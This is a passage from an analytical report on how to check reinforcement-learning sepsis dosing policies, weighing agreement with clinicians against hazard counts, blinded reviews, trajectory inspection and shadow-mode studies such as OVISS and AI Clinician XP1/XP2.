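| Lactate set to 15 levels, from very low to extreme | More treatment as lactate rises | Falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises steadily by about 10% |
| Blood pressure lowered, alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | A steeper rise in vasopressor when all three worsen | Almost the same rise in both cases | A steeper rise when all three worsen |

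When the researchers repeated the blood pressure test on later records from the same hospital, the copying policy did even worse. It recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate worsened as blood pressure fell than when blood pressure fell alone.

The lactate test is less convincing evidence of a dangerous response than the blood pressure test, which measures vasopressor alone. The lactate test combines fluid and vasopressor into one number, so the 15% fall doesn't show which drug the policy cut, although the abstract describes it as a fall in vasopressor. Giving less fluid at a high lactate isn't always wrong, because SCCM warns doctors not to keep giving fluid just to bring lactate back to normal. The fall is also measured from a lactate level two standard deviations below the mean, which may be lower than any patient could have, because lactate is low in most patients and very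 high in a few.

The researchers inferred that the copying policy had learned from end-of-life care. They did not test this by retraining the policy without dying patients, because they had no labels for goals of care. Another possible explanation is that the altered charts combined high lactate with earlier doses that no doctor would have given at that lactate level, and the policy's training data included few such patients.

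Developers could test the end-of-life explanation by training a copying policy on data that excludes periods when a patient had an order for comfort measures only. Sivaraman and colleagues excluded these periods when they prepared records from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital. If the policy still cut treatment as lactate rose, end-of-life care would be a less likely cause. Some withdrawal would remain in the data, because doctors may reduce treatment before they write the order.

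A policy can pass the audit and still recommend the wrong dose. The policy without earlier doses got a perfect rank correlation of 1.00 on the lactate test because its treatment rose at every step. But rank correlation ignores the size of the rise, and a 10% increase in treatment from the lowest to the most extreme lactate could be far too little. The researchers present the audit as a necessary screen and say that a policy that passes still needs testing on patients. They designed both the audit and the policy that passed it.

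A policy may learn to reduce treatment from the records of dying patients whose treatment was withdrawn. A panel of doctors should catch this error more easily than a comparison with records would. Few doctors would accept less noradrenaline for a man with falling blood pressure and rising lactate unless they assumed that he was dying and no longer receiving full treatment. The chart they review should therefore show whether this is the case.

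### Sound doses that score badly

A policy can improve on current care only by sometimes recommending what most doctors would not do. The OVISS policy for vasopressin is a recent example. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025) trained it to decide each hour whether to start the drug, using records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

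The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while their doctors started it in 31%. The policy would also have started the drug in less severely ill patients, at a median lactate of 2.5 mmol/L rather than 3.6. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both the policy and the doctors chose to start the drug, they chose the same hour for 338, or 14%. A developer who required close agreement with clinicians would have rejected this policy.

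Yet patients seemed to do better when their doctors acted as the policy recommended. After adjustment for patients' changing condition, their odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times those of other patients (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate exceeds 4, were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' own decisions.

Confounding could still explain the result. The researchers measured how strong it would have to be with an E-value, the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured factor would need with both the treatment decision and death to account for the whole effect. When deaths are common, the square root of an odds ratio roughly gives the risk ratio, so 0.81 becomes 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, and the E-value is

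E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

An unmeasured factor that made survival and doctors' agreement with the policy each about 1.5 times as likely would be roughly enough to explain the association between them. The same calculation for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess, and either might have an effect of that size.

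The result also depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour ones, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. Adding hospital and ICU characteristics to the analysis of the largest test dataset gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01.

They also checked for bias with an outcome that the policy should not affect, whether a patient died in an odd or even hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.44. The interval includes 1, as expected if there is no bias, but it is too wide to rule out a bias as large as the benefit they reported.

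The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test the policy's timing, though, and Kalimouttou and colleagues mention that a subgroup of one trial hinted at a benefit in less severe shock. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care specialist, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* predicts that outcomes will depend more on the severity of the shock than on any time cut-off, but considers early vasopressin reasonable for carefully selected patients.

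An agreement test would have denied more than half of these patients a better treatment if the policy is right, or spared them an unnecessary drug if it is wrong. The 14% is equally low in both cases, so we can't use it to decide whether the policy is right. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

A large disagreement can also come from a poor model. Liu and colleagues estimated, at a stated confidence of 99%, that 69.9% of doctors' decisions were worse than their system's. That confidence accounts for random variation in the data but not for information missing from the states. The same evaluation showed no significant difference in value between the doctors' care and a policy of giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid, so it is weak evidence that most of the doctors' decisions were worse than the system's.

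### When practice and setting change

Agreement scores compare a policy with particular clinicians at a particular time. The MIMIC-III records stop in 2012, before SCCM's 2026 guidelines, which contain 129 statements, 46 of them on questions the 2021 edition did not address. For patients aged 65 or over, SCCM now suggests an initial mean arterial pressure target of 60 to 65 mm Hg rather than a higher one.

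A policy's agreement with clinicians depends on which clinicians it is compared with. Suppose a 70-year-old has a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg, and the doctors in the records aimed for at least 65 in everyone. A policy that raises his noradrenaline would match the records, but a panel that follows the current guidelines might reject it. A policy that leaves the rate alone would differ from the records, but the panel might accept it.

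Some advice on treating sepsis has reversed within five years. According to *Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis*, the 2021 guidelines weakly favoured adding albumin, a blood protein, to standard fluid, while the 2026 guidelines suggest standard fluid alone for most patients. A policy that recommended albumin could have gone from conventional to unusual without being retrained.

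Other changes don't show up in a dose comparison. SCCM recommends noradrenaline over dopamine, an older vasopressor, and recommends against starch solutions, both on high-certainty evidence. Li and colleagues score all vasopressors on one scale and all fluids on another, so a policy can agree perfectly with a doctor who used dopamine and starch.

Practice also differs between hospitals in the same period. In the OVISS data, doctors at the Californian hospitals typically started vasopressin when noradrenaline reached 0.14, while those at a Pennsylvanian hospital group waited until 0.6. A policy that started it at 0.20 would look slightly late to a Californian panel and very early to a Pennsylvanian one.

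Moving a policy to another department creates similar problems. Nauka and colleagues (2025), cited in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, documented difficulties in applying ICU-trained policies to sepsis patients in emergency care. Those patients may have few test results and no earlier doses for the policy to use. The right treatment may also depend on what the department can provide. In a trial that Nguyen and colleagues describe, emergency patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors did as well as those who received more fluid, but needed more intensive care resources. A panel of intensive care clinicians might readily accept such a plan because their patients already have monitored beds, but an emergency department may have none to spare.

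The panel should therefore come from the kind of department that will use the policy, and developers should repeat the check when guidelines change. Agreement with the clinicians recorded in MIMIC-III can't replace the panel's check, however many patients the dataset covers.

### The case for asking clinicians anyway

Clinicians are still the best people to ask first because they can find gross errors quickly and with little effort. If a programming mistake turns 0.20 into 2.0, any intensive care doctor will notice. Even in Li and colleagues' small pilot, the AI Clinician recommended several vasopressor doses that no consultant accepted.

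Doctors who disagree about the best dose can still agree that some doses are dangerous. Those who argue over 50 or 200 mL of fluid an hour would all refuse to give 3,000 mL an hour to a man with a failing heart. Sivaraman and colleagues' results suggest that doctors agree more about what to avoid than about what to give. In five of their six cases, unaided doctors rarely chose the treatments the system ranked as most dangerous, even though they were divided over which treatment was best.

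Clinicians also know things that the data can't teach a policy. Hospital records contain few examples of extreme doses because doctors know not to give them. The records may therefore give a policy no evidence that such a dose is dangerous, but a doctor can reject it based on what she knows about physiology, other patients and published trials. In the complex cases, unaided doctors made top-rated choices more often than they would have by following the system. Other doctors set those ratings, though, so the gap may exist partly because doctors think alike.

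Before a trial, there is no better reference for an individual dose than clinicians' practice. Guidelines allow a wide range of doses, and off-policy evaluation is least reliable for unusual ones. A developer who ignored clinicians because they are imperfect would have to rely more on guidelines and off-policy evaluation.

This defence holds best where doctors soon see the results of their decisions. If a doctor turns noradrenaline down too far, the patient's blood pressure falls within minutes, so experience should teach her which doses are too low. Fluid overload may develop over days and under several doctors, and the one who gave the extra litre may never learn that it did harm. A panel therefore deserves more trust when it unanimously rejects withholding vasopressors from a man with a mean pressure of 58 than when it unanimously accepts giving another 150 mL of fluid an hour.

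The case for using agreement is much weaker when developers rank policies that have no gross errors. If two policies have count scores of 0.60 and 0.65 and the panel never unanimously rejects either's doses, the higher-scoring policy may only be more conventional. A unanimous rejection is a good reason not to give patients a dose until someone has explained it. Some rejected doses will turn out to be sound, but developers will need evidence from outside the panel to show this.

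## Checks to run alongside the scores

The checks below are meant to find dangerous doses that an agreement score would miss. Most still rely on doctors' judgement, but in a different way.

### Counting hazardous decisions

Before recruiting anyone, developers can list a few things that should almost never happen to a patient with sepsis and count how often the policy recommends them. Festor and colleagues defined four such hazards from expert opinion and published research, covering too much and too little of each drug. They checked for these hazards at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, in both the clinicians' recorded doses and the AI Clinician's recommendations. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

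| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous dose | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
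| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Clinicians made a hazardous choice at 21,489 decision points. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, 6.6% fewer. It did better on hazards A, B and D, while the difference on C was not statistically significant. The significance test assumes that decisions are independent, but each patient contributed many, so these small differences are less certain than the p-values imply.

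Hazard D is the best reason to run this check. In more than a third of Hazard D situations, clinicians gave fluid in the highest dose band to a patient who already had far too much. They did so more often when urine output was low. A policy that copied them would recommend the same fluid and get an excellent agreement score.

But not every hazardous choice is a mistake. When clinicians left low blood pressure untreated, the patients tended to be less ill overall, with low lactate and no sedation, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate it. Others were probably dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude. Choices that fall under hazard B may also be deliberate, because some patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high blood pressure.

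Festor and colleagues also retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. The new policy still recommended hazardous doses at 18,929 decision points, 12% fewer than clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original policy. A penalty only lowers the expected reward for hazardous doses, whereas a hard limit in the software would block them all. Training on the list of hazardous decisions also makes the list a weaker test, because a good result then mainly shows that the penalty worked.

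A policy can also be dangerous without meeting any of the four definitions. The 70 kg man's mean pressure is 58, so a policy that gave him no fluid and no vasopressor would pass. Festor and colleagues varied the blood pressure cut-offs for this reason. Developers should do the same and add hazards that the study left out, such as rapid fluid for patients with heart failure.

### Asking whether a doctor would stop the dose

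A list covers only dangers that somebody thought of in advance. A doctor looking at a particular patient may notice others, but asking whether she agrees with the dose is a poor way to learn what they are.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 doctors each assessed six patients in a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. They set both doses for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation, rated how much they agreed with it and set the doses again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

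A doctor can disagree with a dose and still let it run. Whether she stops it depends on how far it is from the dose she would have chosen and how much harm she thinks it could do before anyone corrects it.

Across the 228 trials, doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes trials in which doctors let the dose run but asked for a senior opinion.

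The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a policy, and made the unsafe ones extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. They acknowledge that this may overstate how often doctors would stop an unsafe dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Doctors would probably miss more errors if they were subtler. The 83% therefore describes how doctors respond to gross errors, and developers testing a policy have to repeat the exercise with that policy's doses.

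The share of safe doses that doctors would stop (29%) matters as much as the share of unsafe ones (83%). If both rates held for a policy whose doses are unsafe 1% of the time, doctors reviewing 10,000 recommendations would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about 3% of the stopped doses would be unsafe. Some doctors may stop doses because they object to automatic dosing in general. To allow for this, developers can mix in recorded doses without labelling them and measure how often doctors would stop those.

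Doctors who stop a dose can still be influenced by it. After an unsafe recommendation, the vasopressor doses they set shifted by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Colleagues can also change a doctor's mind. In one unsafe case per doctor, a nurse argued against the doctor's decision, and two junior doctors who had stopped the dose then allowed it.

### Hiding where the dose came from

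Doctors may judge a dose differently if they know a machine recommended it. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned blinded study called a Clinician Turing Test. It will test AVA, a system that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The researchers aim to recruit 350 clinicians from six American hospitals. Each clinician will read nine cases, each with a treatment plan that comes at random from either AVA or the doctors who treated the patient. The clinician will guess each plan's source and rate its safety and appropriateness.

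The main analysis is an equivalence test. An ordinary test can fail to find a difference because there is too little data. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance and must show that the true value lies inside it. Suppose the margin is 45% to 55% correct guesses. If clinicians got exactly half of 100 independent guesses right, AVA would still fail the test, because the 90% confidence interval would run from 42% to 58%. With the 3,150 guesses planned, the interval would shrink to between 48.5% and 51.5%, or somewhat wider after allowing for repeated guesses by the same clinicians.

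Tundra Space's copy of the registration, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support for Sepsis and ARDS*, lists a start date of December 2025 and an expected finish in May 2026. The group does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

Some of the same researchers have finished a similar study in primary care. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) asked ten clinicians to review 799 visits. Each visit came with a list of diagnoses and orders, such as blood tests and referrals, from either a model or the clinician who saw the patient. The models' diagnoses were equivalent to the clinicians', within a margin of one disagreement per visit, but their orders were not. Reviewers had about 1.3 more disagreements per visit with the main model's orders than with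 the clinicians'. Dosing is more like ordering than diagnosis, because dosing and ordering are both decisions about what to do next.

Passing AVA does not show that a policy is safe. Suppose a policy recommends a lethal dose in 1% of cases and is otherwise indistinguishable from a doctor. If clinicians recognise every lethal dose as the machine's and guess the rest, they will be right 50.25% of the time, which is well inside the margin. A policy that has copied a harmful habit from clinicians would also pass. A safe policy might fail just because it recommends 97 mL an hour where a doctor would write 100, so developers should round the doses first.

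Treatments or diagnoses can differ in quality even when reviewers can't tell who produced them. *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* describes a study of emergency diagnoses in which reviewers answered "can't tell" about the source 84% to 94% of the time, yet scored the model's diagnoses above the doctors'. AVA's safety ratings may therefore be more informative than the guesses about the source, although they are only a secondary outcome.

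Blinding is more useful when reviewers judge the treatments themselves and can reject both. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues did this with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments (*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, 2021). They paired its recommendations with the treatments doctors at a Bangkok hospital had chosen, and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists to rate each treatment without knowing its source.

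| Panel's verdict | Treatment pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 166 |
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment unacceptable | 19 |
| Only the system's treatment unacceptable | 47 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

In the 147 pairs where the treatments differed, the panel rejected 47 of the doctors' treatments and 75 of the system's. A simple match rate would have counted the system as wrong in all 147, although the panel accepted the system's treatment in 72 of them. It would also have counted the doctors' treatment as correct in the 28 pairs where the panel rejected both.

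"Unacceptable" here meant out of line with the hospital's practice, not necessarily harmful. The treatments dated from 2017 and 2018, and practice had changed by the time of the review in 2019. IBM funded the study. The most important gap for anyone copying the design is that the panel never reviewed the identical pairs, so it couldn't find mistakes that the doctors and the system shared. In a dosing study, reviewers should rate the identical pairs too.

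### Inspecting the policy's strangest recommendations

Random cases show how a policy usually behaves. To find out where it goes wrong, developers can pick the cases that look most suspicious and read the patients' notes. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) tried this on a version of the AI Clinician that they rebuilt from its published code.

Ji and colleagues chose cases in two ways. First, they looked for states in which the policy recommended much more treatment than clinicians usually gave, and clinicians had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. Second, they used the policy's own model of how patients respond to treatment to simulate each patient's course under the policy five times, and looked for patients whose predicted outcome was far better than the real one.

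One patient for whom the policy recommended aggressive treatment was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians treating patients in her state most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor dose of 0.13. Her notes recorded signs of fluid on the lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid.

The recommendation was based on a tiny sample. Clinicians had taken the recommended action in only six of the state's 632 appearances, and all six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. If the true survival rate were 92% under both treatments, there would still be a 60% chance of all six patients surviving.

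The patient with the surprisingly good prediction had died after developing lung cancer and pneumonia. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, although no dose of fluid or vasopressor could have treated the cancer.

Two patients can't show how common such faults are, so Ji and colleagues searched the rest of the data. They took the 100 states in which clinicians followed the policy's recommendation least often. In 99 of them, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor, but in 87 the policy recommended one. These states made up 26.2% of the training data. The simulated recoveries were also unrealistic. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. Ji and colleagues think this is partly because the original code cuts off long stays and treats the cutoff as a discharge.

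A panel could have identified many of these doses as unusual, but its scores wouldn't have led the developers to the six patients or the cut-off stays. The method can't estimate how often a policy errs, because the cases are chosen because they look bad. Knowing how the patient fared may affect reviewers' opinion of a dose, so they should judge it before reading the rest of the record. The search for aggressive treatment misses dangerous undertreatment, so developers should also run it in reverse.

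### Shadow mode and the bedside

Every check so far can use old records or invented patients. Shadow mode runs the policy on a hospital's current patients without showing its recommendations to the doctors treating them. This exposes late results, missing measurements and differences between today's patients and those in the training data.

The AI Clinician's developers registered two such studies in London. In one, XP1, off-duty intensive care doctors review batches of recent patient data. They state both doses before and after seeing the AI's, according to *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, MedPath's copy of the registration. They then rate the AI's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study also tracks how often the necessary data are available and how long the system takes to respond.

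MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to move the system to the bedside in four intensive care units and show its doses to doctors in real time. It lists three questions for the doctors: whether the dose seems appropriate, too high or too low; whether they will change their prescription because of it; and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The answers separately measure what doctors think of the dose, whether it influences them, and whether they think it is dangerous. The simulation study also used the third question, but here it is about a real patient.

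Neither study appears to have published results by early December 2026. XP1 had a target of 15 participants and was due to finish in August 2024, according to the copy of its registration at Syfrah (2022). XP2 had a target of 64 and was due to finish in June 2023, according to Syfrah (2023). The investigators tested the system's safety in XP1, according to XP2's registration, which gives no figures. Both studies are also small. Even if doctors made 64 independent decisions and never intervened, the true intervention rate could be as high as 4.6%.

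Shadow mode can't show how the policy's doses would affect patients, because nobody receives them. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, warns that running a system silently also complicates informed consent, since the system may produce information that could have helped the patient. Developers need to decide beforehand what an off-duty reviewer should do if she sees a patient in danger.

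### An order of work

The order matters because some checks take little effort and others take up clinicians' time, and because a developer who has seen the results can always find a rule that the policy passes. Suppose a team with a new sepsis policy writes down these rules before scoring anything.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hazard limits | The four hazards above, with the cut-off for hazard A raised from 55 to 60. The software blocks any such dose. |
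| Acceptance | A clinician accepts a plan if both doses are within the lowest and highest rates she would leave running. |
| Zero counts | Each one is a fault unless reviewers find an error in the study itself. The true rate of faults must be below 2%, with 95% confidence. |
| Human baseline | The policy's count score may be at most 0.10 lower, and the whole 95% interval must respect that limit. |
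| Shadow mode | Doctors may want to stop the policy's doses at most 10 percentage points more often than the recorded ones, again for the whole interval. |

**Hazard limits.** The team runs the policy on 1,000 patients kept out of training and gets 50,000 hourly recommendations. Of these, 900 are hazardous, compared with 1,000 of the clinicians' recorded doses. The team still investigates the 900 and finds that most leave a low blood pressure untreated. The policy receives only a four-hour average, which hides brief drops. The team adds the latest reading and retrains the policy, which then makes 380 hazardous recommendations. The software blocks these and asks a doctor to review the patient, and the team reports them as hours without a recommendation. At this stage the team also runs the counterfactual audit and inspects the most aggressive recommendations, since neither requires a panel.

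**Zero counts.** Next, 30 clinicians judge one decision from each of 300 new patients, with three clinicians per decision. In seven cases, none of the three accepts the policy's plan. Two doctors from outside the panel read the full notes for all seven and rate the policy's plan and the recorded one without knowing which is which. In two cases, the panel's screen had shown the wrong pump rate, and new clinicians accept the plan after the team corrects the rate. In four, the policy recommended a lot of fluid for a patient with heart failure, a diagnosis that isn't among its inputs. In the last case, it recommended starting noradrenaline unusually early. The reviewers can't agree whether that was wrong, so under the rule it counts as a fault.

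Five faults in 300 is 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, so the policy fails. The team adds heart failure to the policy's inputs, retrains it, repeats the hazard count and recruits a panel for 300 different patients. Reusing the first 300 would test the policy on cases the team had just fixed. This time there is one fault and the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, so the policy passes.

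**Human baseline.** On the second set of patients, the policy's count score is 0.71, and the clinicians' doses score 0.74 when their colleagues judge them. The difference is −0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.01, so the policy passes. The version that overloaded patients with heart failure had scored 0.70 and would also have passed, which is why the team reviews the zero counts before looking at the average. Among patients on vasopressors, the policy scores 0.58 and the clinicians 0.66, mostly because panel members find the policy's noradrenaline doses too high. The rule doesn't cover this subgroup, but the team will examine it more closely in shadow mode.

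The policy now runs silently, in **shadow mode**, at the hospital where the team hopes to use it. For one hour of each of 400 patients' stays, an off-duty doctor sees the policy's dosing plan and the recorded one, unlabelled and in random order, and says which, if either, she would stop. The doctors would stop 88 of the policy's plans and 76 of the recorded ones. For 57 patients, they would stop both. The difference is 3 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 6.5, which is within the limit.

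The team then reads the notes for the 31 patients for whom a doctor would stop only the policy's plan. In 12 of them, the policy had used an old lactate value because the new result had not come back from the laboratory. The historical records listed each result at the time the blood was drawn, so this delay did not appear in testing. The team changes the software to withhold a recommendation when the lactate value is out of date, and repeats the shadow run.

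If the second run goes well, the next step is a bedside study like XP2, in which the treating doctor sees the policy's suggested dose and can ignore it. XP2's registration describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial, which would test whether patients do better.
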